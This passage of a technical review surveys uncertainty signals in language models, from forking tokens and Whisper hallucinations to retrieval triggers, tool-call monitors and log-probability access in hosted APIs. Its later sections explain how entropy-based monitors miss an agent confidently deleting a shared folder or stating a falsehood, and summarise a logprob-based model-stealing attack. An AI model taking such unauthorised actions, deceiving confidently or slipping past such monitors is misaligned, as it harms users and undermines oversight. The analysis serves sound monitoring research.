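| Mistral-7B, 300 GSM8K problems | 72.3% | 37.6% |
| Full GSM8K, 1,319 problems | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| MATH-500, 500 problems | 63.7% | 30.4% |

When Zhao repeated the test with three random seeds, the gap averaged 9.1 points and ranged from 5.2 to 13.8, well below the original 21.9. Overall accuracy on the full GSM8K set works out to about 90%, compared with 63% in the first test. A random sample of 300 would not differ that much by chance, so something other than the number of problems must have changed between the runs.

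Length is a complication here too. With only five samples, entropy can rise by chance. If a model would give one answer 80% of the time and another 20% at every step, its five samples all agree about a third of the time and split otherwise, so the measured entropy can jump from zero to 0.50 nats while the model's uncertainty stays the same. Longer solutions have more chances for such a rise. When Zhao averaged the error rate over all possible numbers of accepted answers, accepting the shortest solutions first did almost as well as the steady-fall rule (0.310 and 0.311, where lower is better). But when each rule accepted 221 answers, the steady-fall rule was more accurate, at 68.8% compared with 65.6%. A steady fall was also still weakly related to correctness after a statistical control for length.

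Zhao also reports that confidence based on token probabilities becomes less calibrated as a solution goes on, with the calibration error rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This may be because only long solutions have an eighth step. At the first step, the conversion from log-probability to confidence gave every solution a value between 0.802 and 0.818, so the error was roughly the gap between 0.81 and the overall accuracy of 0.63. If long solutions are wrong more often, the error rises at later steps even if the token probabilities are no worse.

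The steady-fall rule did not beat voting as a way to choose which answers to accept. It used about 1,500 tokens per problem, while a vote of three complete solutions used 831. When the software accepted the same share of answers as under the rule, choosing those with the most agreement, 70.6% were right. However, the rule can flag a doubtful solution before it is complete. Based on only the first two changes in entropy, steady solutions were right 65.7% of the time and the others 49.0%, with about 60% of the sampling.

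### Single tokens that decide the answer

A solution can also change course at one token. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call a token a forking token if choosing another probable token in its place would lead to a very different final answer. They looked for forking tokens in the answers OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave to 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

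The model first wrote an answer by greedy decoding. At each position, the researchers then inserted each candidate token with a probability of at least 5% and had the model complete the text 30 times. Weighting the final answers by the candidates' probabilities gives a distribution over outcomes at that position. Suppose the next word is "Mia" with a probability of 0.6 and "Robin" with 0.4, and that 90% of the continuations from "Mia" but only 5% of those from "Robin" end with the answer Mia Sara. Before the choice, the chance of that answer is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 56\%$, and it rises to 90% once the model has written "Mia".

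The names come from a real case, though those numbers do not. The model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the model wrote that the actress was Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. After that, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong name. Confidence in the final answer was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last, so a monitor that checked only the end of the text would have measured high confidence.

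Some forks occurred at tokens that seem unimportant. In one mathematics problem, the most likely answer changed from $504 to $3,528 when the model opened a bracket instead of writing "by". The share of answers with at least one sudden change ranged from 0% in a coin-flipping task to 63% in a task of joining the last letters of names. It was 27% on GSM8K and 43% on MMLU.

DeepConf is poorly suited to finding forks in the reasoning because it averages confidence over a window of 2,048 tokens, and a drop at one token barely changes that average. Checking each token separately could detect the drop, but could not distinguish a fork from a harmless choice of wording.

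*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling noise caused much of the movement in the 2024 results, in which the distribution over outcomes shifted at almost every token. If half of the continuations from a token lead to answer B, an estimate from 30 samples is typically wrong by about 9 percentage points, so two neighbouring positions can appear to differ by 10 points or more when their true distributions are the same. With 1,000 samples, the typical error falls to 1.6 points.

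The new study repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two open 8-billion-parameter models, drawing 200 samples for each candidate token, or 1,000 on two of the questions. The main test used 1.77 billion tokens. With this many samples, the curves became smooth nearly everywhere, but sharp changes remained at a few forks. The variation between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly as independent random sampling predicts. Forking tokens therefore appear to be real but rare, and most other tokens have little effect on the answer. Because the new study did not repeat the GPT-3.5 tests, it is still unclear how many of the changes found there were noise.

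Neighbouring positions usually have nearly the same distribution, so *Forking Fast* combines their samples. It first looks for sudden changes, then averages only between them to avoid blurring a fork. This method finds forks just as accurately with about a quarter of the samples, but for the largest forks the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Silico, an AI agent from the research company Goodfire, carried out the study and wrote the first draft under human direction. The code is public.

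Even with this saving, the method is a way to study a finished answer, not to monitor one as the model writes it. The original analysis used about a million tokens per answer, and a quarter of that would still be enough to generate many complete solutions and vote among them.

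## Systems that act on low confidence: decoding again, searching, revising and pausing

DeepConf reacts to low confidence by abandoning a solution. Other systems try again, search for sources or have the model revise its answer, and a system that controls other software can wait for a person's approval. The result then depends on how well these steps work as well as on how well the system detects errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a trigger selects 100 of the wrong answers and 160 of the right ones for revision. If revision corrects 40% of the selected wrong answers and spoils 10% of the selected right ones, the number of right answers rises by $40 - 16 = 24$. If it spoils 25% of the selected right ones, the gain is zero, although the trigger detects errors equally well in both cases.

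### Whisper's second attempts

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Part of it works like a language model, writing the transcript one token at a time from the sound and the text so far. It handles 30 seconds of audio at once, and a bad transcript of one segment can disrupt the next. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe rules for catching such failures:

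1. The software decodes the segment at temperature 0 with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial transcripts as it goes.
2. It calculates the mean log-probability of the tokens, and compresses the text with the standard program gzip.
3. If the mean log-probability is below −1, or the text is more than 2.4 times as long as its compressed version, the software raises the temperature by 0.2 and decodes again. It can repeat this up to a temperature of 1.0.
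4. To detect silence, it combines two conditions: a probability above 0.6 for a special "no speech" token, and a mean log-probability below −1.

A mean log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.37. The compression test looks for repetition, which gzip compresses well. A 240-character transcript fails the test if it shrinks to fewer than 100. Whisper therefore uses both a measurement made during generation and a check of the finished segment, and the two can catch different errors. When a model is stuck repeating a phrase, each repetition may make the next one more predictable, so the log-probability can stay acceptably high while the text fails the compression test.

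Radford and colleagues added the rules one at a time and measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The table shows the average over seven sets of long recordings.

| Rules in use | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding only | 11.0% |
| Beam search added | 10.6% |
| Decoding again at higher temperatures added | 10.6% |
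| Silence rule added | 10.2% |
| Text of the previous segment added as context | 10.0% |
| Limit on the first timestamp added | 10.0% |

The paper reports that each step lowers the error rate overall, but the results before and after adding the second attempts are identical on all seven sets. Perhaps the second attempts almost never changed a transcript, or someone copied the row by mistake. The table therefore gives no evidence that decoding again improved the transcripts. The silence rule has better support, since it lowered the error rate on six of the seven sets.

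Word error rate is also a poor measure of invented passages. If an hour of speech contains 9,000 words, an invented ten-word sentence adds only 0.1 percentage points to the rate, however damaging it is.

### Invented passages in Whisper's transcripts

The silence rule misses the speech recogniser's confident errors. If nobody is speaking but the model writes a fluent sentence with a mean log-probability of −0.3, the software keeps the sentence, even if the "no speech" token had a probability of 0.9.

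Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, looked for phrases and sentences in Whisper's output that did not exist in any form in the audio. In spring 2023, they sent 13,140 short recordings to OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. After one speaker said "Cinderella danced with the prince and", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" After another speaker described a rescue by the fire department, it added a sentence about a blood-soaked stroller.

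To find these passages, the researchers transcribed each recording twice, selected cases where the two transcripts differed and were longer than the true one, and checked them by hand. They confirmed inventions in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Of the 312 affected transcripts, 38% contained something they judged harmful, such as violence, an invented health condition or a false claim of authority. Inventions were more common for people whose recordings had longer stretches without speech, which are typical of aphasia.

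The true rate may be higher than 1.4%, because this method misses any invented text that Whisper repeats word for word, just as semantic entropy misses a repeated error. Koenecke and colleagues used the service's default settings without comparing alternatives, so they measured what users received, not the effect of any particular rule.

Beam search at temperature 0 involves no random draws, so if the hosted service used the rules from 2022, the variation between runs may mean that some of the invented text came from the second attempts. Small rounding differences or an update to the service could also explain the variation. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) also reports that two runs at identical settings usually produced slightly different transcripts and different invented text.

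Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, tested the signals behind Whisper's rules on 3,611 transcripts by Whisper large-v3. Human annotators had marked 23.8% of these as containing hallucinations, meaning fluent text with no basis in the audio. A simple classifier trained on the mean log-probability, the compression ratio and the "no speech" probability reached an F1 of 23.6%, whereas flagging every transcript would have scored about 38%. The three signals were therefore a poor basis for this alarm, but they may still be useful for ranking transcripts, since a different threshold might have raised the classifier's F1.

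A classifier trained on Whisper's hidden states did much better, with an F1 of 62.1%. It caught 67% of the affected transcripts, and 58% of its alarms were correct. All three detectors that Jasiński and colleagues compared (one using text measures, one using a language model and one using hidden states) missed the same 12% of hallucinations, nearly all of them single added words such as "was" or "The". The researchers did not use the alarms to correct transcripts, so their results don't show how many hallucinations a better trigger would remove.

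Outcomes are easier to measure on recordings without speech, because the correct transcript is empty and any text is invented. Rates of invented text vary widely. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025), according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% for the same model on another set of clips.

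Aparin and colleagues lowered that 86.9% to 27.3% by steering the hidden states in the part of Whisper that processes sound, with slightly more errors on real speech. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) report in *Calm-Whisper* that changing some of the model's attention heads gave a reduction of over 80% on audio without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. Both teams changed how the network works instead of reacting to a low score, and both measured the effect on the transcripts. Much of Whisper's problem on audio without speech is therefore fixable, but these results are not evidence that its confidence rules work.

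### FLARE: searching when a sentence looks doubtful

A second attempt by the same model adds no information, whereas a search can. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, an early system that decides when to search from the probabilities of the tokens. For each new sentence, it works as follows:

1. The model drafts the sentence without looking anything up.
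2. If every token has at least a set probability, the system keeps the draft.
3. Otherwise, it turns the draft into a search query, either by deleting the doubtful words or by having a language model write a question about them.
4. The model writes the sentence again with the retrieved documents in its prompt.

Deleting doubtful words from a search query prevents errors in those words from misdirecting the search. In the paper's example, a model drafts a sentence saying that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. A search for the whole sentence might return pages about Pennsylvania, while the query "Joe Biden attended" doesn't include the wrong university.

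A single low-probability token triggers a search in FLARE, so longer sentences are more likely to trigger one. If each token's probability independently has a 5% chance of falling below the limit, for instance because several wordings are possible, a 20-token sentence has a $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ chance of triggering a search. Jiang and colleagues found that searching for 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well, so FLARE is more a way to skip some searches than a way to detect rare errors.

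They tested it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on at most 500 questions from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference. 2WikiMultihopQA questions combine two facts, StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no and need everyday knowledge, and ASQA questions are ambiguous and have several right answers.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
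| No search | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 |
| One search, using the question | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 |
| A search for every sentence, using the previous one | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 |

FLARE did improve the final answers, but most of its largest gain came from drafting ahead rather than from token probabilities. On 2WikiMultihopQA, FLARE scored 12 points higher than searching with the previous sentence. A version that searched for every sentence and used the whole draft as its query reached 48.8%, which accounts for 9.8 of those points. Deleting low-probability words from the query accounts for the other 2.2 points, or about 11 questions out of 500.

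The trigger's effect varied by task. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy stopped rising once the system searched for about 60% of sentences, so skipping the remaining searches saved work but didn't improve the answers. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell when the system searched for more than half of the sentences, because irrelevant documents interfered, so choosing when to search did improve the answers. FLARE brought no significant gain on two other datasets, one of open-ended explanations and one of short conversational replies.

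Jiang and colleagues also prompted the model to write its own search commands, but this version reached only 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA. That comparison is now out of date because developers have since trained models to call search tools. However, the probability trigger still misses errors when the model is confident. If the model gives "University of Pennsylvania" a high probability, FLARE keeps the sentence and never runs the search that would have corrected it.

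### The Entropy-Guided Loop: showing a model its own doubts

The Entropy-Guided Loop has the model revise its answer without any outside source. Correa and de Matos (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Loop*, of the company Monostate, tested it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model writes a complete answer, and the software asks for one revision if any of these conditions holds:

- the perplexity of the answer is above 1.4, which corresponds to a typical token probability below 0.71;
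- the entropy of any token is above 1.5 nats, calculated over the most probable alternatives;
- at least three tokens had a probability below 0.5.

For the revision, the model receives the question, its first answer and a report on the doubtful tokens. The report lists each token's probability, the main alternatives and the three tokens on either side. In one example, the question was whether artificial general intelligence is likely by 2030. The model wrote "likely" with a probability of 28%, and the alternatives were "unlikely" (25%), "possible" (20%), "uncertain" (15%) and "improbable" (12%). The entropy was 1.56 nats, just above the limit. The revised answer was more cautious.

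People rated the answers on a scale on which a more expensive reasoning model scores 100%:

| Version | Quality | Answers revised | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no revision | 78.3% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Perplexity as the only trigger | 87.3% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| Full trigger, report without alternatives | 89.8% | 31.2% | 1.00 |
| Full trigger, report without surrounding words | 92.4% | 31.2% | 1.00 |
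| Full system | 94.7% | 31.2% | 1.00 |

The loop costs about 1.7 times as much as a single answer and, according to Correa and de Matos, about a third as much as the reasoning model. Its speed is less clear. They estimate that revisions add 12% to the average response time, but they also report in their summary that the loop takes 6 to 110 seconds, compared with 2 to 4 for a single answer and 5 to 12 for the reasoning model.

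This study does test whether the final answers got better, but the size of the gain is hard to believe. About 69% of answers went out unchanged, so for an overall gain of 16.4 points, the revised ones would have had to improve by an average of $16.4 / 0.312 = 53$ points. The loop would also have removed three quarters of the small model's shortfall. To do that, the trigger would have to select nearly all the weak answers, and the revision would have to repair most of them. In the tests of the Calibrated Entropy Score, token entropy ranked answers far less accurately than such a trigger would need to.

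The share of answers revised is also puzzling. In the paper's sample of 50,000 tokens, 10% had a probability below 0.4. If these were spread evenly, a 100-token answer would contain about ten, and three are enough to trigger a revision. At that rate, nearly every answer of a paragraph or more would need revising, unless the low-probability tokens were concentrated in a minority of answers.

Correa and de Matos report an expected calibration error of 0.088, but they mistakenly summed the gaps in their five bins instead of averaging them. The average gap, weighted by the number of tokens in each bin, is about 0.02. They also do not explain what makes a single token right or wrong in an open-ended answer.

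The evidence on quality comes from a hand-picked set of technical and open-ended questions plus small samples from standard tests, and the paper does not state how many answers people rated. It also lacks the most informative comparison, in which the model revises the same answers without seeing any report, so the gains may come partly from a second look, regardless of what the report contains. Removing the alternatives from the report lowered performance by 4.9 points, which suggests that the details matter, but the report without them still identified the doubtful tokens.

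### Tool calls and the price of a pause

An agent is a system in which a model chooses actions, such as sending a message or running a command, and carries them out through tool calls. Some actions, such as deleting a file, may be impossible to undo, whereas a reader can ignore a wrong sentence. A monitor can score the complete call before it runs and hold it back for a person to check.

The choice of score matters more for tool calls than for ordinary text, because much of a tool call is fixed format. Suppose a call to transfer money has 40 tokens. The brackets, field names and most of the values have probabilities close to 1, but one piece of the account number has a probability of 0.4. The mean log-probability is −0.023, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.98, so a rule based on the average would let the call through. The lowest token probability would reveal the problem.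 Neither score would help if the model had confidently copied an account number from the wrong email.

The hidden-state check's risk estimate in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* also rose at a single position, but token probabilities may stay high there. The check covered only unsupported parameters, but a call can fail for other reasons, such as a missing file or a service that is down.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on the action as well as the score. Let $q$ be the share of paused calls that are really wrong, $r$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, $L$ the loss from a wrong call and $c$ the cost of a pause. Pausing pays if

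$$q\,r\,L > c$$

Suppose a review takes two minutes, a wrong call takes an hour to repair, and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong calls. Pausing then saves time on average if more than 4.2% of the paused calls are wrong, and even a weak score might be enough to pick out such calls. If a wrong call only wastes half a minute on a search, pausing never saves time. For a payment or a deletion that nobody can reverse, it may be better to ask for approval every time and ignore the score.

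Pauses also add up over a long task. If an agent makes 50 correct calls and the monitor wrongly stops 5% of them, the person faces 2.5 needless interruptions on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. Someone who has approved many harmless calls may start approving calls without looking, which lowers $r$ and makes each later pause less useful. A fair test of such a monitor would therefore measure completed tasks, damage and the reviewer's time as well as the score's AUROC.

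### Predicting behaviour before the first token

A system could act even earlier if it could predict how a response would turn out before the model began to write. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They first used the probes to save computation. The model normally wrote an explanation before choosing a category, such as positive or negative for a review. If the probe confidently predicted the model's choice, the system returned that category immediately and skipped the explanation.

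Ashok and May set the confidence threshold on held-out examples, choosing the lowest one at which at least 90% of the probe's confident predictions were right. Across 27 classification datasets, the method reduced computation by 65% on average. Accuracy rose by about half a point on average, and the largest loss was 1.3 points. Accuracy could rise because when the probe failed to predict the model's answer, that answer was often wrong, so some of the probe's mistakes left accuracy unchanged and others improved it.

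This is a clear improvement in the final outcome, but the gain is in computation saved. The probe was also trained and tested on similar questions. When trained on other datasets for the same kind of task, it saved even more computation (81%) but lost 2.3 points of accuracy on average.

The same approach can warn of particular kinds of behaviour. In one test, the model had instructions to refuse malicious requests, and the probe predicted whether it would refuse or comply. The probe made confident predictions in 83% of cases, and over 90% of those were right. On two sets of questions, some of them unanswerable, it made confident predictions in 15% and 44% of cases about whether the model would decline to answer. Low-confidence answers were much harder to predict, and the probe made confident predictions in only about 4% of cases.

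Another probe predicted whether the model would fail to follow a required format. For JSON, it made no confident predictions on one of three datasets. On the others, as few as 84% of its confident predictions were right, below the 90% target. Ashok and May describe their method as giving a provable guarantee, but the standard guarantee of conformal prediction covers all new cases together and does not automatically apply to the subset on which a probe is confident.

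An agent could use such a probe to pause before writing a call that is likely to have the wrong format, but the probe could not reliably predict whether the content would be right. When Ashok and May trained probes to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, the results were close to random. They suggest that a probe can detect only information the network already encodes, which may not include whether an answer is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had more success with a classifier trained on trivia questions, so the poor results may be partly due to the task and to the simple linear probes that Ashok and May used.

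### A certain model can still do the wrong thing

A model can have low entropy when it takes an action nobody authorised or makes a dishonest statement. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the model gives a probability of 0.99 to a command that deletes a shared folder. If the rest goes to one alternative, the entropy is about 0.06 nats, so none of the triggers in this section would stop the command. If the model splits its probability equally between two suitable names for a new backup file, the entropy is 0.69 nats, although both choices are harmless and within its instructions.

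The same reasoning applies to deception. If a model's instructions or training favour hiding a fact, a false statement may be its most probable continuation, and the model can write it with low entropy. This is an inference from what entropy measures, not a finding from an experiment on deceptive answers. The Alice-Bob prompt gives some indirect support, because models wrote confident wrong answers when the text called for a weak student. Lying might also raise entropy if the model divides probability between the truth and the lie, so the direction of the effect could differ between models and situations.

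Probes trained on the behaviour itself suit this problem better than entropy does. The probe that predicted compliance with malicious requests learned from examples of complying and refusing, which were labelled the same way regardless of how certain the model was about its tokens. Training a probe to recognise deception would require examples in which researchers know that the model was deceiving rather than mistaken, and those labels are much harder to obtain than a record of whether it refused.

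Authorisation is easier to check, because the rules exist outside the model. Software can compare a command with a list of permitted folders, require approval for deletions, or give the agent an account that cannot delete shared files. In the disk-space example, each of these would stop the command whether its probability was 0.40 or 0.99.

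## Hosted models: which probabilities a user can see and trust

Every trigger that reacts to low confidence needs token probabilities, and whether a developer can read them depends on who runs the model. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can record the full next-token distribution. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider decides what to return through its application programming interface (API). It always returns the answer, but it often leaves out the probabilities and at best returns a short list of them for each token.

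### What the providers return

OpenAI's newest models return log-probabilities only when they answer without reasoning first. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* (November 2026 version), developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they presumably can return log-probabilities with reasoning off.

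According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, as of October 2026, a developer can request up to 20 alternatives per token, though the service sometimes returns fewer. The probabilities cover only the tokens in the returned message's content, which excludes hidden reasoning and tool calls. Tool calls come back in a separate field, so a developer could not use these probabilities to find a doubtful token in an account number passed to a tool.

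If a user switches reasoning off to get the probabilities, they describe the answer the model gives without reasoning, which may differ from the one it would give after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Google once promoted access to log-probabilities but has withdrawn it from newer Gemini models. In July 2025, Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* showed developers how to get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with up to 20 alternatives per token. By August 2026, J_Kvt had reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the feature still worked on 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models. J_Kvt was told that this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. Google Cloud's general reference still described the settings in March 2026, so a documented setting may not work on a particular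 model.

Anthropic offers a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API use Claude models. As of October 2026, this layer ignores both log-probability settings, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, and most unsupported settings produce no error message. A monitor that treated a missing value as zero uncertainty would therefore approve every answer. Anthropic intends the layer mainly for testing, and the page does not cover its main API.

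| Provider and date | Models | Log-probabilities | Alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | Up to 20 |
| Google, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Up to 20 |
| Google, August 2026 | Gemini 3.X | No | None |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible layer | No | None |

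Oracle, a cloud company, also hosts models. Its undated reference *Namespace Logprobs* describes a list of the most likely tokens plus the token the model wrote. Including the written token matters when sampling picks one from outside the list.

Access can also change without warning. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from spring 2026, one developer found that requests to GPT-5.2 had started failing in the previous few days. Another found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the written token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.4 later accepted a request for 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a thread from late 2025, a Gemini user described nearly a year of similar changes.

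### Why providers restrict them

The best-documented reason is that probabilities reveal information about the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider could use them to copy a model's final layer, which converts a hidden state of perhaps a few thousand numbers into tens of thousands of logits. The logits for any prompt are therefore a combination of the same few thousand patterns. With logits from enough prompts, an outsider can count the patterns, which gives the size of the hidden state, and then reconstruct the layer in an equivalent form.

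Carlini and colleagues combined the lists of top tokens with a setting that lets users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. This let them recover the final layers of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and find the size of the hidden state in GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make this harder.

This history explains why providers limit list length and the combining of settings better than it explains why they remove log-probabilities altogether, because the attack recovers only one layer of the model. Providers may also remove them because probabilities make it easier to train a competing model to imitate the original, and because listing the tokens for each step of hidden reasoning would reveal that reasoning. These are inferences, since neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason.

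### What a list of top tokens loses

Suppose a provider returns only the three most probable tokens, and two models have these distributions:

| | Listed probabilities | Unlisted tokens | Full entropy (nats) | Entropy from the list | Entropy after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | None | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Model E | 0.20, 0.01, 0.01 | 78 tokens at 0.01 each | 4.01 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

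Model D is nearly certain, while Model E has 78% of its probability outside the list. Entropy calculated from the list is almost the same for both. Rescaling the three probabilities to add up to one makes E look slightly more certain than D. Gabriel and Wang's first-token score rescales its top 100 probabilities in the same way.

A developer can avoid this mistake by keeping track of the missing probability, which rescaling discards. E's listed values add up to 0.22, so 0.78 is missing, and no unlisted token can have a probability above 0.01, the lowest value on the list. The unlisted tokens therefore contribute at least $0.78 \times \log(1/0.01) = 3.59$ nats to the entropy, which brings the total to at least 4.01.

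There is also an upper limit. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, point out that the missing part is largest when the missing probability $Q$ is spread evenly over the $N$ unlisted tokens:

$$\text{missing entropy} \le Q\log\frac{N}{Q}$$

They measured $Q$ on 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model. With ten tokens listed, the median was below 0.0001. At that value, the list misses at most 0.002 nats, even with the model's vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. A short list is therefore nearly complete for a typical token, but the median gives little information about the unusual tokens a monitor is meant to detect.

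### The Entropy Production Rate

Moslonka and colleagues designed the Entropy Production Rate (EPR) for such lists and presented it at ECIR 2026, an information retrieval conference. EPR is the mean token entropy, calculated from the listed probabilities without rescaling them.

A weighted version learns how much each rank in the list should count. For each of 15 ranks, the software calculates $-p\log p$ at every token and records the mean and the maximum over the answer. A simple classifier trained on labelled answers then combines these 30 numbers into a confidence score.

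The table shows AUROC averaged over four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. HalluDetect is an earlier trained detector that also uses token probabilities. Both trained methods learned only from TriviaQA.

| Method | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Missing pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, ten extra answers | 0.754 | 0.641 | 0.694 |
| EPR | 0.774 | 0.653 | 0.820 |
| HalluDetect | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.846 |
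| Weighted EPR | 0.843 | 0.693 | 0.869 |

On TriviaQA, plain EPR ranged from 0.746 to 0.814 across the models, and weighted EPR from 0.820 to 0.858. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, all the methods did much worse, and training helped less. For the last column, Moslonka and colleagues wrote 50 questions about one company's annual report and tested whether the scores could be used to identify answers the model had written without the relevant pages. That is useful for finding failed searches, but it does not measure how well the scores identify wrong answers.

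For the model they examined most closely, performance stopped improving at around eight to ten listed tokens, so a list of 20 is probably long enough. However, they ran all their tests on open models through vLLM, not a commercial API. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* included OpenAI models in its tests of the Calibrated Entropy Score. Neither score can be computed for models that return no log-probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra.

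### Estimating a closed model's uncertainty with an open one

If a provider returns only text, a second model can supply the probabilities. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, tested this on GPT-4:

1. They collected ten GPT-4 answers to each of 100 prompts.
2. They trained a small open Llama model with 3 billion parameters to imitate these answers. Another small model learned to tell the imitations from the originals, and training continued until it no longer could.
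3. For a new question, they passed GPT-4's answer through the small model and recorded the logits at each token.
4. They converted these logits into a reliability score, averaged over the least reliable tokens.

The mean AUROC for GPT-4 over three sets of questions was 0.732, against 0.620 for the best method that compared several GPT-4 answers. Cui and colleagues report this difference of 0.112 as an 18.2% improvement, which is a relative figure.

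Most of the benefit may be available without training the small model to imitate GPT-4. On TruthfulQA, the small model scored 0.778 before training and 0.808 afterwards, while the best comparison of GPT-4's own answers scored 0.661. About four fifths of the final lead was there before training. The method seems to measure mainly how plausible the text is according to a second model, which makes it a check on finished text that uses probabilities.

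A second model may flag some of GPT-4's confident errors, but a small one may also flag a true, obscure fact that only the larger model has learned. The second model's score is also not always better than one computed from the original model's values. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, a score from its own logits reached 0.752 on TriviaQA, while the small model's score reached 0.694.

### The same answer with different numbers

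Filtering, for example, can change the probabilities a provider returns without changing the answer. Model B, which gave Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, has an entropy of 1.08 nats. If the operator sets top-p to 0.7, only Canberra and Sydney remain, and the entropy falls to 0.69 nats. At a top-p of 0.4, only Canberra remains, with a probability of 1 and an entropy of zero. Greedy decoding picks Canberra in all three cases, so a user cannot tell from the text which distribution the provider reported.

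Moslonka and colleagues state that OpenAI's API typically reports values from the raw logits, before temperature is applied. In October 2026, OpenAI's description of the setting did not specify this. A developer can check by sending the same request at two temperatures and comparing the values for the first token.

Rounding can also change the probabilities between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100 both times, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first and then 100 gives 101. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of additions inside the network, so one user's probabilities can depend on how busy the server is.

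Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of the calculations constant, all 1,000 texts were the same. Such small differences are most likely to change a monitor's decision when a score is close to its threshold.

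Compression can cause larger shifts. Providers can store a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, which changes the logits slightly. If the gap between two options' logits shrinks from 3 to 2, the leading option's probability falls from 95% to 88%. The answer stays the same, but it now fails a rule that requires 90%.

A provider can also replace a model while keeping its name. If Model A replaced Model B, the answer would still be "Canberra", but the entropy would fall from 1.08 to 0.154 nats and any threshold set on the old model would be wrong. OpenAI lists some models under dated names, such as GPT-5.5 of 23 April 2026, but in October 2026 its reference had no dated names for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. The reference also described a "system fingerprint" that developers can use to watch for changes in the software and hardware behind the service. Developers can send a fixed set of questions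 every day and record the log-probabilities, which may reveal a change before the answers do.

Deliberate changes are possible too: Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, altered a model's uncertainty while keeping its answers the same.

### Checks that need only the text

Checking the text against outside sources avoids these problems. If a model writes that Australia's capital is Sydney, a search will show that it is Canberra, whichever provider hosts the model, and even if the provider returns no probabilities or changed the model overnight.

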